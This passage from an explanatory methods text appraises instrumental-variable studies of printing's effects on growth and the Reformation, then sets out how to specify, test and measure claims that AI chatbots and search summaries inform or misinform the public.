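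*Information Technology and Institutions Supporting Human Capital Accumulation and Exchange*, CORDIS's report on a later EU-funded project of Dittmar's, describes how researchers collected records of what professors at Italian universities taught and earned. After printing arrived, both teaching and pay shifted towards the natural sciences. What universities chose to teach and reward is a more direct sign of a change in knowledge than the size of a city's population.

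### Printing and the adoption of Protestantism

Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, estimated that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. His sample covers cities in central and western Europe that are known to have had inhabitants by 1500, and his instrument is again distance from Mainz. He also adjusted for distance from Wittenberg, because Luther lived there, and from Zürich, because the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli did.

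In an earlier version of *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2012) found the large effects only when he used the instrument. In a simple count, press cities were slightly less likely than others to become Protestant, partly because many presses were in Italy, where every city stayed Catholic. When he adjusted for population and for whether a city governed itself, the association became positive but was not statistically significant.

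In *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2021) also take account of why some cities were readier for printing than others. They suggest that towns with a public mechanical clock had craftsmen who could work metal precisely, which made it easier to set up and repair a press. Richer or more enterprising towns may have been quicker to get both clocks and presses, so the study uses an instrumental variable for clocks too. It is based on whether a town was in a part of Europe that saw two or more solar eclipses within a century between 800 and 1283. They argue that repeated eclipses made people curious about the heavens, which encouraged them to build astronomical instruments and eventually clocks.

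Of the 764 cities in their sample, 30% had a clock by 1450 and 22% had a press by 1500. A clock raised a city's chance of getting a press by 34 to 40 percentage points. To estimate the effect of presses on religion, they used distance from Mainz, as Rubin had done. The table shows the estimated percentage-point increase in a city's chance of being Protestant by each date if it had a press.

| | 1530 | 1560 | 1600 |
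|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, 2012 version | 52.1 | 43.6 | 28.7 |
| Boerner and colleagues | 33 | 42 | 36 |

The two studies share an author, an instrument and much of their data, but the effect fades over the century only in the first. Rubin suggested that it faded because printing mattered most when the Reformation was new, and politics mattered more later. The newer estimates give little support to that explanation. In both studies, the effect is positive at all three dates.

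Distance from Mainz looks like a fragile instrument in this sample. Boerner and colleagues grouped cities by country when they calculated their standard errors, because cities in the same country share many influences. By the usual calculation, distance clearly predicted which cities had a press, but with only 19 groups this calculation can make an estimate seem more certain than it is. They also ran a bootstrap, which repeatedly simulates the data, and got a p-value of 0.234. This means that an association at least this strong would arise about 23% of the time if distance had no effect.

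The instrument also failed in the German-speaking lands, where it matters most. Most of the evidence comes from the Holy Roman Empire, the collection of states that covered Germany and its neighbours, because Spain, Italy and Scandinavia had almost no religious differences between cities. Boerner and colleagues found that, among 126 German-speaking cities, those nearer Mainz were no more likely to have had a press, and they did not try to estimate the effect on religion. Dittmar had found the expected pattern in 85 German-speaking cities. Whether the instrument works in this region evidently depends on which cities a researcher includes and what else the regression adjusts for.

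One of Boerner and colleagues' further checks shows what happens when an instrument is weak, meaning that it barely predicts the treatment. Repeated eclipses were rare in Germany, so in a sample of 2,033 mostly small German towns they barely predicted which towns had clocks. The calculation then divides by a number close to zero. The resulting estimate was that a clock raised a town's chance of having a press by 238 percentage points, although no probability can rise by more than 100. The researchers acknowledged that the figure was too high and attributed it to the weak instrument.

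A city's official religion is also an imperfect measure of what its people believed. Town councils often made the decision, and some members wanted the Church's property. After a 1555 peace agreement, the ruler of each territory in much of the Empire chose its religion. Boerner and colleagues argue that rulers had less influence over larger cities and often took account of opinion in the towns. Even so, these studies measure whether a city changed its institutions, which could happen without most residents changing their beliefs.

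Rubin looked to pamphlets for the mechanism linking presses to the Reformation. Preachers read them aloud to people who could not read, and because transport was expensive, a text usually spread when a printer in another town reprinted it. Among German-speaking cities, 43% of those that had produced a religious pamphlet before 1530 had become Protestant by that year, compared with 30% of the others. A gap this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.163), and printers in towns that already favoured Luther had more reason to print his work.

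### Distances from other places

Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, asked whether distance instruments show anything about the place they measure distance from. The economist Davide Cantoni had found that German cities closer to Wittenberg were more likely to be Protestant by 1600. In the main test, Zhao repeated Cantoni's regression 25 times, each time replacing Wittenberg with another place. Distance from 24 of the 25 places also predicted Protestantism, though in one case only at the looser 10% significance level. The places included Karl Marx's birthplace, a random point in the Black Forest and Rome. On a common scale, closeness to Rome appeared to promote Protestantism more than three times as strongly as closeness to Wittenberg.

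Zhao attributes this to spatial correlation, the tendency of nearby places to resemble each other. Protestant cities were concentrated in some parts of Germany and Catholic cities in others. Distance from almost any point varies smoothly across the map, so it will usually correlate to some extent with a regional pattern, whatever caused the pattern.

A set of simulations supports the same point. Zhao drew a square map on which distance from one random point completely determined each place's chance of adopting a new religion. Zhao then ran a regression using distance from a second random point, which had no influence. The irrelevant distance was statistically significant at the 5% level in 94.3% of 100,000 trials with 1,000 places each. When 50 centres spread the religion instead of one, the irrelevant distance was still significant at the 1% level in 60% of trials.

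The 94% is not an estimate of the error rate of published studies. The simulated chances of adoption contained no random variation, so even a faint correlation was easy to detect among 1,000 places. Real cities differ for many local reasons, which makes faint correlations harder to detect, and most studies adjust for other factors. The 25 substitute places are stronger evidence because they come from real data and a regression with a full set of adjustments.

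A flawed instrument can distort the final estimate. The economists Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann had used distance from Wittenberg to argue that Protestantism raised literacy in nineteenth-century Prussia. When Zhao used distance from Rome or Geneva instead, Protestantism appeared to lower literacy, and with Vienna it appeared to have no effect. Distance from Wittenberg is also very closely related to distance from Berlin, and distance from the Prussian capital could have affected literacy for reasons unrelated to Luther. When Zhao adjusted for distance from Berlin, distance from Wittenberg no longer worked as an instrument and the estimated effect of Protestantism on literacy disappeared.

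Zhao also doubts the method's historical premise that Luther's ideas spread gradually outwards from Wittenberg. If they had, cities further away should have printed them later, but Zhao found no such delay in the 63 cities that printed Luther's works between 1517 and 1530. Many of his pamphlets were printed both within 400 kilometres of Wittenberg and beyond that distance. About 83% of these first appeared in both areas in the same year, and the average delay was roughly a month. These records cover only places where Luther's works were printed, so they don't show when his ideas reached towns without a press.

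Zhao's case against Mainz is more limited. The regressions with substitute places and the contradictory results for literacy all concern Wittenberg. For Mainz, Zhao relies on how printing spread. More than 120 cities across 12 present-day countries had had presses by 1480, so Zhao sees no reason to think distance still mattered by 1500. But Dittmar points out that 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press in 1500. He also found that among German-speaking cities without a press when the Reformation began in 1517, those closer to Mainz were no longer more likely to get one during the rest of the century. That fits his account, in which distance stopped mattering once the technique was no longer secret, although the best locations near Mainz may also have had presses already.

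Dittmar had run his own placebo test twelve years earlier, recalculating the effect of a press on city growth using distances from five other cities. The table gives his estimates and t statistics. The last column gives the standard errors, calculated by dividing the size of each estimate by its t statistic.

| Distance from | Estimated effect of a press, in log points | t statistic | Implied standard error |
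|---|---|---|---|
| Mainz | 0.58 | 2.03 | 0.29 |
| Venice | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| London | 1.20 | 0.34 | 3.5 |
| Wittenberg | 2.21 | 0.64 | 3.5 |
| Amsterdam | −3.00 | 0.95 | 3.2 |
| Paris | −14.25 | 0.12 | 119 |

Only Mainz gives a statistically significant result, and Dittmar concluded that distance from Mainz was uniquely important. Four of the other five estimates, those for Paris, London, Amsterdam and Wittenberg, can't support that conclusion. The Paris estimate would mean that a press reduced a city of 100,000 people to less than one inhabitant. Estimates this extreme are typical of a weak instrument. Distance from these four cities probably did little to predict which cities had presses, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero. This is some evidence that Mainz was special in the first stage, because a random distance would not have predicted adoption as well. But it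 doesn't support the exclusion assumption, since closeness to Mainz could predict both printing and growth for some unrelated reason.

The estimate based on distance from Venice has half the standard error of the Mainz estimate, which suggests that distance from Venice predicted the location of presses quite well. This is plausible because Venice was the leading centre of printing in Europe by 1500. Yet the estimate is close to zero, and its 95% range, from about −0.2 to 0.4, does not include 0.58. Perhaps distance from Venice affected growth in other ways, for instance because trade was moving away from the Mediterranean. If so, Venice is a bad instrument, but the same objection could apply to Mainz, and we can't tell from the table which is the better instrument. A more informative test would measure, for many substitute cities, how well distance predicts presses and how well it predicts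 growth before and after 1450.

Another of Zhao's objections applies to Dittmar's regression, which adjusts for latitude and longitude. A city's latitude and longitude determine its distance from Mainz, so it is unclear what it means to change the distance while holding them fixed. The regression adjusts only for simple trends across the map, such as faster growth towards the north. Distance can therefore explain only how cities around Mainz differ from those trends, and many things could make cities in the middle of western Europe differ from them.

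### Spatial noise and standard errors

Spatial correlation also makes results look more certain than they are. A larger sample makes an estimate more precise only if each observation adds new information. Twenty towns in one valley may share a dialect, a bishop and a trade route, so a researcher may learn little more from all twenty than from three or four. If the researcher treats them as twenty independent cases, the standard error will be too small.

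In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Kelly tested how often this happens. He examined 27 studies of persistence, which trace present-day differences between places to events in the distant past, and replaced their data with spatial noise, random numbers that are similar for nearby places. The historical variable could often "explain" the noise at high levels of significance. In a VoxEU summary with the same title, he recommends that researchers replace first the cause and then the outcome with noise, and see whether the result survives. A later version of the 2019 paper (Conley and Kelly, 2024) turned this idea into two formal tests and added a new regression procedure.

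Kelly also recommends a simpler check, the Moran statistic. A regression leaves part of each city's outcome unexplained, and the Moran statistic measures whether these unexplained parts are similar in neighbouring cities. If they are, the regression is missing something regional. Boerner and colleagues calculated the statistic in response to Kelly's criticism and treated a value above 2 as a sign of trouble. The regressions that explain clocks and presses had values of 1.58 and 1.15. For religion the values were 1.56 in 1530, 3.73 in 1560 and 2.39 in 1600. Boerner and colleagues caution that the figures for religion come from a different kind of regression and are not strictly comparable.

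By this standard, only the estimate for 1530 lacks the warning sign. It also held up better when Boerner and colleagues grouped the cities by local territory (210 groups) instead of by country, which left the estimates for 1560 and 1600 statistically insignificant, with p-values of 0.13 and 0.16. The 1530 estimate of 33 points is therefore the best supported of the three, and it covers the period when a link between pamphlets and conversion is most plausible. It still depends on distance from Mainz being a valid instrument.

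A study that compared AI use and beliefs across counties or countries would face the same difficulty, because neighbouring places tend to have similar incomes, languages and news media. Studying a large number of places would not solve it. A researcher could easily find a link between chatbot use and beliefs, with a tiny p-value, when both followed a regional pattern older than chatbots.

### Competition among printers

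One way to avoid these problems is to use an instrument that does not vary smoothly across the map. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers. They also changed the treatment to competition between printers, and studied how it affected what printers produced and what happened in the city afterwards. Dittmar's first study had put a city with one printer and a city with ten in the same category. But as Dittmar and Seabold explain in their summary for LSE, trading books between cities was very expensive, and many cities had a single printing firm, which had little reason to cut prices or take risks with new material.

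In *New media, competition and growth*, Dittmar uses data on more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities between 1454 and 1600. When the owner who ran a firm died early, the firm's output fell sharply, but new printers entered the city's market, and competition increased and stayed higher. A printer's death usually has little to do with a city's prospects, so it can serve as an instrument for competition. Because the date of death is known, a researcher can also compare the same city before and after.

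Dittmar and Seabold found that competition among printers predicted what they printed. Cities that printed more Protestant works were more likely to change their institutions, and cities that printed more business textbooks grew faster. They report that both patterns held when they used printers' deaths to check them. The textbook finding strengthens Dittmar's earlier explanation for the growth of ports, because it connects growth to a particular kind of knowledge. It also fits Johns's view that the effects of printing depended on how people organised the trade.

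Printers' deaths are a more convincing instrument than distance, but they also require the exclusion assumption that a death affected the city only by changing competition. An epidemic could violate that assumption. Plague killed many of the printers' customers too, and the CORDIS report describes how epidemics in this period led cities to expand public services, which later helped them grow. A city that lost a printer to plague might therefore have grown faster even if no new printer had arrived. The evidence is strongest for printers who died when there was no epidemic.

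## Stating the claim: which system, which use, compared with what

Dittmar got a clearer answer about printing when he narrowed his question from presses to competition between printers, and narrowing claims about AI helps in the same way. "AI is making people misinformed" could be about someone who asks ChatGPT about immigration, someone who reads the summary above Google's search results, or someone who has never used a chatbot but reads articles written with the help of one. AI could affect these three people differently, so no single study can confirm or refute the claim.

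### Six parts of a testable claim

A testable claim specifies the system and its version, the kind of exposure, the population, the outcome, the period, and the comparator (the condition the system is compared with).

The version and date matter because companies keep changing their systems, so a result may not hold for long. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025 (*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025).

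The population matters because some groups use AI much more than others. According to *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT*, a chart from the American pollster Pew Research Center, 61% of adults under 30 used ChatGPT in February 2026, compared with 19% of those aged 65 or over. An experiment on students would reveal little about pensioners, who may trust a chatbot more or less than students and ask it different things.

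The table turns the vague sentence into three claims that researchers could test.

| | Research with a chatbot | Summaries in search results | The whole public |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | GPT-4o and two similar chatbots, 2024 | Google's AI Overviews, 2026 | All language models released since November 2022 |
| Exposure | One session of research | Summaries that appear during ordinary searches | Direct and indirect |
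| Population | UK adults recruited online | American adults who use Google | All American adults, including those who avoid AI |
| Outcome | Belief in false statements about four political issues | Correct answers about the month's news | Belief that vaccines cause autism |
| Period | Immediately afterwards | After one month | 2022 to 2026 |
| Comparator | Web search without AI features | The same search pages without summaries | The same country without language models |

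A randomised trial in the UK tested a claim similar to the one in the first column and found no evidence for it. To test the second claim, a researcher could hide the summaries from a random half of a group of volunteers and quiz everybody a month later. The third claim is much harder to test because nobody can keep AI-written text away from half a country. The effects could also go in opposite directions, since chatbots might leave their users better informed but leave the public as a whole knowing less about local politics by drawing readers away from newspapers.

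### Chatbot, search engine or no help

The choice of comparator can determine whether a study finds an effect. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative survey experiments in the United States, on crime rates and vaccine safety. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, to use Google Search or to have no help. People with ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantially more than people with Google. They did understand the material they had looked up better than people with Google did.

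Suppose, with invented numbers, that people answer 50% of questions correctly with no help, 64% with Google and 65% with ChatGPT. The three comparisons are linked by simple arithmetic:

(ChatGPT − no help) = (ChatGPT − Google) + (Google − no help)

15 = 1 + 14

ChatGPT raised scores by 15 points compared with looking nothing up, but made almost no difference compared with looking things up in the ways people could before it existed. A headline could correctly report either result.

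For a claim about everyday life, the best comparison is with what people would otherwise have done, which is usually a mixture of things. In this example, ChatGPT's effect is 1 point compared with searching Google and 15 points compared with not looking anything up. If 60% of the people who ask ChatGPT a question would otherwise have searched Google and 40% would not have bothered, the average effect is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 15 = 6.6 points, assuming the tools help both groups equally. Few studies measure this mixture. A chatbot that answers no better than Google could still raise public knowledge if it is convenient enough that people look up more things.

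### The UK trials

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, compared chatbots with search in more detail. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. They recruited UK residents online and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each participant then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Of the 1,147 people in the main trial, 584 used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and 563 used a search engine.

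The trial had two comparators. The topics that a participant did not research showed how ratings changed without research, and the search group showed how they changed with another tool. The changes were small on a seven-point scale. Average agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points in the chatbot group and 0.08 in the search group, and agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 in the chatbot group and 0.10 in the search group. Chatbot users also finished sooner, taking an average of 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8 for the search group.

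Luettgau and colleagues compared the tools using a statistical model of how much researching a topic widened the gap between belief in true and false statements. Research widened the gap by an estimated 0.26 on the model's scale. The effect was 0.02 larger with a chatbot than with a search engine (95% range for the difference: −0.09 to 0.13).

The title's "as effectively as" is too strong for this result. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. To show that the tools were equivalent, the whole 95% range would have to fit within those limits, but it extends past both. The data are compatible with a chatbot disadvantage of about a third of the average benefit of research (0.09 ÷ 0.26) and with an advantage of half that benefit (0.13 ÷ 0.26). The trial is strong evidence against the fear that these chatbots left people believing more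 falsehoods than before, because agreement with false statements went down.

The abstract gives a total of 2,858 participants, but only 1,147 of them were in the comparison of AI with search. The other 1,711 took part in separate trials in which everyone used GPT-4o. For some of them, the researchers had instructed the model to flatter the user or to argue for one side. Neither instruction made a detectable difference, but the model that argued for one side was told to use only accurate information, so the trial could not measure the effects of a dishonest chatbot.

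Participants in these trials were unusual in that only 6% had never used a chatbot and fewer than 3% were over 65. At least one answer in the researchers' key is also doubtful. Some researchers did claim that lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, but the key counted it as false to say that some scientists had claimed this. A participant who learned of the claim would have scored as more misinformed.

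The main limit on the result today is its age. The UK AI Security Institute warned in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary for general readers, that the findings could change as companies release new models. The comparison is also dated. The search group used search without AI features, but people who use Google now often see an AI Overview first, so a new trial of "chatbot versus search" would partly compare one AI system with another.

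### BallotBot and the official voter guide

A researcher can also give both groups the same information and vary only how they get it. Ash, Galletta and Opocher did this in *BallotBot*, before California's November 2024 vote. They built a chatbot from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and had it answer from the state's official voter guide. They gave 1,463 voters either the chatbot or the guide itself as a web page. The voters answered questions about one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties, and were paid for each correct answer.

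The groups did about equally well on basic questions, whose answers were near the start of the guide. On questions that required reading further, voters with the guide got 75.7% right, and voters with BallotBot scored 13.7 percentage points higher. The BallotBot voters also answered these questions about seven seconds faster and were much less likely to be very sure of a wrong answer.

Everyone had the guide or BallotBot on screen during this quiz, so the scores show what people could find, not necessarily what they had learned. More than a third of the messages to BallotBot were copied and pasted quiz questions. A week later, Ash and colleagues gave a similar quiz, without either source, to the 1,169 people who came back. The guide group got about 66% right, and the BallotBot group scored 0.3 points lower, with a standard error of 1.7. BallotBot helped people answer questions while they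 had it, but there is no evidence that they remembered more.

Participants who had returned to BallotBot that week scored 9 points higher than those who had not. Some may have learned from it, but self-selection could also explain the gap. Returning participants were older and more likely to be Democrats, and they may have been following the election more closely anyway.

The guide is a demanding comparator, and only 54% of the participants who had received a copy said they usually or always read it. For a voter who would have thrown the guide away, the realistic alternative to BallotBot is a television advert or nothing, and BallotBot might do better in that comparison. The result also doesn't apply to ChatGPT, which draws on much more than one official document.

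### How researchers measure exposure

An effect on users matters to the public as a whole only if enough people use the system. The simplest way to find out how many do is to ask people, but the result depends heavily on what the question asks.

Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible UK voters in the four days after the general election of July 4, 2024. Asked to choose from a list of sources of political information that included newspapers and television, 9% of respondents chose AI chatbots. Another question asked what people had used chatbots for in the previous four weeks, and 32% of the 1,024 chatbot users chose current affairs or political issues, or 13% of all respondents. The institute described this group as seeking information relevant to their electoral choice. The option mentioned the election but also covered any other political news, so the share who consulted a chatbot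 about how to vote was probably smaller.

American figures vary in the same way. In a February survey of 5,119 adults, 13% used chatbots to get news (Pew Research Center, 2026). In another Pew survey in August, 15% got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never did (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). In October, 8% of 5,273 adults surveyed by Pew said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

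| Country and date | What people reported | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| UK, July 2024 | Chose chatbots from a list of sources of political information | 9% |
| UK, July 2024 | Had asked a chatbot about current affairs or politics | 13% |
| US, February 2026 | Use chatbots for getting news | 13% |
| US, August 2026 | Get news from chatbots often or sometimes | 15% |
| US, August 2026 | Get news from chatbots often, sometimes or rarely | 35% |
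| US, October 2026 | Are using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |

The American question was only about elections, so the 13% and the 8% don't show that British voters rely on chatbots more than Americans do. Comparisons over time have similar problems. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* shows a rise from a third in 2024. Pew's 2024 question was whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, which includes anyone who tried one once and gave up. By 2026 it was asking whether they ever use one. That change alone should have lowered the figure, so the growth is probably real.

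Surveys also help researchers decide which systems to study. In Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*, 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 24% used Google's Gemini and 6% used Claude. A harmful effect found only in Claude would reach far fewer people than the same effect in ChatGPT.

Self-report works worst for AI that people did not choose to use. In *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026), 59% of adults said they saw such summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Another 9% were not sure how often they saw them. Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, people may have become better at noticing them, or both.

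People are also poor judges of how accurate the answers are. In the UK survey, 87% of those who had used chatbots for political information and gave an opinion found the answers accurate. In Haner's figures, 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots said they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. Respondents can't report errors they don't notice, and those are the errors most likely to change their beliefs.

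Browsing records avoid some of these problems. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) used records of searches in March 2025 and found that people clicked on links to other websites less often when an AI summary appeared. Such records show that a summary was on the page, whether or not the user remembers it, but not that anyone read it. Self-selection also remains a problem. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that Google showed an AI Overview for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and only 9.5% of others. Someone who wants a single fact may click less than someone who wants to reach a particular website, with or without a summary.

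Companies have the most complete records, but outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish. Google reports that more than two billion people see AI Overviews, but that figure doesn't include what they searched for or came to believe. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites an estimate that Google had 92% of AI search traffic in August 2025, while ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and four other chatbots shared the remaining 8%. A survey limited to chatbots will therefore miss most of the contact people have with AI answers.

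None of the three methods captures indirect exposure. A chatbot company's records don show it, and people probably don't know to mention it in a survey. The UK survey did ask whether people had seen news articles that they suspected AI had written, but suspicion is a weak measure because readers don't suspect good machine-written text and may suspect clumsy human writing.

### What an audit can show

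Researchers can also audit an AI system by sending it questions and examining the answers. Because they control the questions, they can separate a change in the system from a change in what people ask. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries on Google in 2024 and 2025. The share of American searches that returned an AI Overview rose from 42% to 67%. In the seven countries that had the feature in both years, the share for queries about Covid rose from 1% to 66%. Since the queries were identical, Google must have changed its policy or its technology.

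An audit's percentages still depend on which queries the researcher picks. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 queries from Google's list of trending US searches in March and April 2026, and only 13.7% returned an AI Overview. The figure is probably low because few of the queries were questions, rather than because Google had cut back sharply in a few months. Given the rates they found for questions and for other searches, only about 8% of the queries can have been questions. If half had been, the same rates would have given 37% overall. Neither audit weighted its queries by how often people make each kind of search, so neither measures how many summaries a typical American sees.

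Xu and colleagues then broke the summaries into 98,020 separate claims and compared each one with the web pages that Google cited for it. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims: 4.1% conflicted with the pages, and 7.0% did not appear in the text that the researchers could retrieve. This tests whether claims match their sources, not whether they are true, so a claim that repeats a false web page would pass and a true claim with the wrong citation would fail.

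The two audits' findings also conflict on source credibility. Aral and colleagues found that AI search cited less credible sites than ordinary search did, while Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited more credible ones. The audits used different queries, on different dates, and measured credibility differently. Aral and colleagues used the categories of one rating database, whereas Xu and colleagues used a continuous score combining several sets of expert and public ratings. It will remain unclear which of these differences explains the conflict until someone scores the same results both ways.

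NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a smaller audit that usefully compared chatbots with search engines. NPR (the American public radio network) and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

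The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted a debunking only if the answer corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. For the comparison with search, NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the story at all. A page of search results failed if all the relevant links on it repeated the falsehood. By that standard, chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, and the AI summaries above the results failed more often than the results themselves.

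The standard is lenient on search engines, since one accurate link at the bottom of the page is enough to pass, even though few people may click on it. It can also be lenient on chatbots. For example, when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it. It did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

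Thirty questions about 15 stories, two per story, also provide less information than 30 unrelated questions would, because a chatbot that finds a good fact-check of a story will probably answer both questions about it correctly.

Google objected that the questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. This is a good reason not to conclude that chatbots mislead a quarter of their users. It is a weaker objection to the test itself, which was meant to find out how chatbots answer when somebody asks about foreign propaganda. Such questions may also become common for a few days after an attack.

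### From a wrong answer to a changed belief

Even a perfect audit measures only what a system tells people. Several more things must happen before a wrong answer increases the number of people who hold a false belief. The table shows these steps for a million adults, using invented numbers.

| What has to happen | People left |
|---|---|
| Adults in the population | 1,000,000 |
| They ask a chatbot about a false story | 10,000 |
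| The chatbot fails to correct the story | 2,500 |
| They read the false part of the answer | 1,250 |
| They believe it | 500 |
| They did not believe it already | 300 |
| They would not have picked it up from another source | 120 |
| They still believe it a month later | 60 |

An audit supplies one number in this table, the 25% failure rate that reduces 10,000 people to 2,500. The other steps require evidence about people, and some of those steps depend on how a company designs its product. For example, Aral and colleagues report that in one of their earlier experiments, adding reference links made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong.

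The table also leaves out the 7,500 people who got a good answer. If 150 of them gave up a false belief they would otherwise have kept, and 120 others acquired one, the chatbot would have reduced the number of believers despite failing a quarter of the time. This may be why belief in false statements fell in the UK trial even though chatbots of that generation often made factual mistakes.

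## Measuring knowledge, belief and public discourse

Researchers can't observe beliefs directly, so they infer them from how people answer surveys, what they write and which pages they open. All three can change while beliefs stay the same.

### Five outcomes and a question for each

A study has to measure several outcomes separately, because an AI system can change one without changing the others. The questions in the table are about the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella.

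| Outcome | Meaning | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Ability to give a correct answer | Which three diseases does the MMR vaccine protect against? |
| Belief | How true someone thinks a statement is | How true is it that the MMR vaccine causes autism, from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true)? |
| Confidence | How sure someone is of an answer | How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that your last answer was correct? |
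| Attitude | A judgement for or against something | Do you support or oppose requiring the vaccine for schoolchildren? |
| Expressed opinion | What someone says to other people | If a friend asked you about the vaccine, what would you tell them? |

A mother might learn from a chatbot that the vaccine doesn't cause autism and still oppose requiring it because she thinks parents should decide. Her belief would have changed but not her attitude. Expressed opinion can also differ from belief, since a nurse who has doubts may keep quiet about them at work. People answering the last question in the table only predict what they would say. To measure what they do say, a researcher has to collect posts, letters or conversations.

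### Discernment and calibration

Discernment is average belief in true statements minus average belief in false ones. Suppose people rate a set of statements from 1 to 7 before and after a month with a chatbot, and the averages come out like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 5.0 | 5.6 | +0.6 |
| False statements | 3.0 | 3.4 | +0.4 |
| Discernment | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 |

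People mostly became more willing to believe statements, whether true or false, and only slightly better at telling them apart. A company could therefore report that its chatbot had informed people if it tested only true statements, and a critic who tested only false ones could report that it had misled them.

Discernment would also rise by 0.2 if belief in the true statements stayed at 5.0 and belief in the false ones fell to 2.8, which most people would consider a better result. A study should therefore report both averages as well as the difference. Using only crude hoaxes as the false statements would make any source of information look useless at correcting errors, because nearly everyone already rejects them and their ratings can't fall much.

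Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When well-calibrated people are 80% confident in their answers, about 80% of those answers are right. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 70% and average confidence from 65% to 85%. People would know more, but their overconfidence would grow from 5 points to 15, and they might be less willing to check their answers. In the BallotBot experiment on California's ballot measures, by contrast, voters with the chatbot were less likely to be very sure of a wrong answer.

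A person can be perfectly calibrated without knowing any of the answers, for example by flipping a coin for every true-or-false question and reporting 50% confidence. The Brier score reflects both calibration and knowledge. For each question, it counts a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtracts the person's confidence and squares the result. A lower average across questions is better. A right answer with 90% confidence scores 0.01, a wrong answer with 50% confidence scores 0.25, and a wrong answer with 90% confidence scores 0.81.

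### Guessing, looking things up, cheering and pleasing

Someone who picks at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time. If 55% of people answer such a question correctly, the usual correction for guessing estimates that 40% knew the answer and that a quarter of the other 60% guessed it (40 + 15 = 55). The correction fails when one wrong option is tempting, because guessers then do worse than chance. Offering "don't know" as an option reduces guessing, but cautious people choose it more often than bold people who half-know the answer just as well. A chatbot that only made its users more willing to guess could therefore appear to have increased their knowledge.

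People taking an online quiz can also look up the answers, especially in studies of chatbots, where participants who have just used one may still have it open. Researchers can ask participants not to look things up, set a time limit, or add a question so obscure that a correct answer suggests cheating. Time limits penalise slow readers and people working in a second language. Excluding suspected cheats can bias the comparison if one group cheated more than the other, because the remaining groups are no longer alike.

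In partisan cheering, people answer a factual question in the way that flatters their side. A supporter of the governing party may say that unemployment has fallen without believing it. The usual remedy is to pay for correct answers, as the BallotBot study did. If the gap between the parties shrinks with payment, some of the gap was cheering. But payment also gives people another reason to look things up, and it rewards them for giving the answer they expect the researcher to mark correct, even if they don't believe it.

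Finally, some people say what they think the researcher wants to hear, which psychologists call a demand effect. For example, participants who have just talked with a chatbot that argued for rent control can guess why they are then asked about rent control. Researchers can hide the purpose among unrelated questions, but this makes the survey longer. They can also ask again later in what looks like a separate survey, but some participants drop out before then, as a fifth did in a week in the BallotBot study.

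Researchers can also ask embarrassing questions through a list experiment, in which people report how many statements on a list are true of them without saying which ones. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used one to estimate how many people on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, had ever used AI to help complete a study. Of 504 people asked directly, 11.3% said yes. Another 1,996 people saw lists of three statements, some with an extra statement about using AI. If the average count were 1.20 without the extra statement and 1.34 with it (invented figures), about 14% of people would have counted it as true of them.

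The list experiment's actual estimate was 14.2%, too close to the direct question's 11.3% to show that anonymity made people more honest. It was also less precise, even with four times as many people. Its 95% range ran from 9.7% to 18.7%, compared with 8.7% to 14.3% for the direct question. To match that precision, the list experiment would have needed roughly ten times as many people as the direct question.

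### Respondents who agree with everything

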